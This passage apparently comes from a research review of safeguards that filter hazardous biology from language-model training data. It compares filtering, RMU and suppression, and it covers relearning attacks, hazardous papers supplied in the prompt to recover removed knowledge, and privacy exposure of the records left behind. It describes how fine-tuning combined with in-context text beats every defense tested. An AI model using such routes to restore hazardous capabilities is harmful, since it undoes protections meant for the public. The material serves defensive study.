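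| Document filtering with suppression | +1.01 | +3.94 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

With filtering alone, the loss on biology rose about a third as much as the loss on medicine. This is further evidence that omitting knowledge from training weakens related knowledge, though the ratio is rough because the biology and medical questions come from different tests. The filter also removed a fifth of all the training text, probably including some biology.

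The last two methods start from the same document filter, so comparing each with filtering alone shows the effect of the extra removal. In the largest model, RMU after training added 0.69 to the loss on biology, while suppression during training added 0.15. Both added about three points to the loss on medicine. In the model with 113 million weights, the two methods added about the same to the loss on biology, so suppression during training seems to do less damage to related knowledge only in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi also used weaker suppression in the largest model, which may explain part of the improvement.

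Technical details of training can affect a related capability more than the choice of method does. Training software keeps running averages of recent gradients and uses them to smooth each step. When suppression and ordinary training shared these averages in a small model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when they did not. Biology was damaged even more than medicine. General loss was nearly the same in both cases, so a developer who tracked only general performance would have missed the damage.

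All these models could relearn medicine with fairly little training. Even the most resistant one needed only about two million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount in its original training. Suppression increased the training needed twentyfold compared with filtering alone, but models that had only been filtered needed very little.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Omitting a fact from training can keep it out of the model's weights, but the model can still use that fact if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one.

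This fits the view that related capabilities remain intact and help recover the removed one, except that here the missing information comes from outside the model. The filtered models had kept enough general language and biology to use it. Circuit breaking prevented both filtered and unfiltered models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

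A company that runs its own model could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers. That doesn't work for published weights, since anyone can put a paper in the prompt.

### Exposure of the remaining records

The privacy onion effect, in which deleting some training records made others easier to detect, appeared in models trained from scratch on filtered data. Keeping hazardous text out of training therefore doesn't guarantee the privacy of the remaining records.

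The effect depends on which records are missing. Carlini and colleagues saw no change in exposure after random deletions, but exposure rose after they deleted records that had masked others. A topic filter might be closer to the second case. Suppose the training data contains 40 reports on patients with a rare infection, and the filter removes 39 of them but misses the last because it uses only one term on the blocklist. The other 39 would have masked the remaining report, so leaving them out would probably make it easier to identify as training data.

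This prediction is based on image classifiers. The filtering studies described here measured knowledge, general ability and relearning, but they do not report testing whether the remaining documents became easier to detect. Other studies may have tested this.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues released would be a good place to start, because the filtered and unfiltered versions differ only in their data. Researchers could test whether membership inference works better on the remaining biology documents in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones. They would need to control for repetition, because matching the amount of training took slightly more than one pass through the filtered data. The filtered models were therefore trained on some documents twice, and that alone could make those documents easier to detect. A model trained with the same number of randomly chosen documents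 removed would have the same repetition without the gap in biology.
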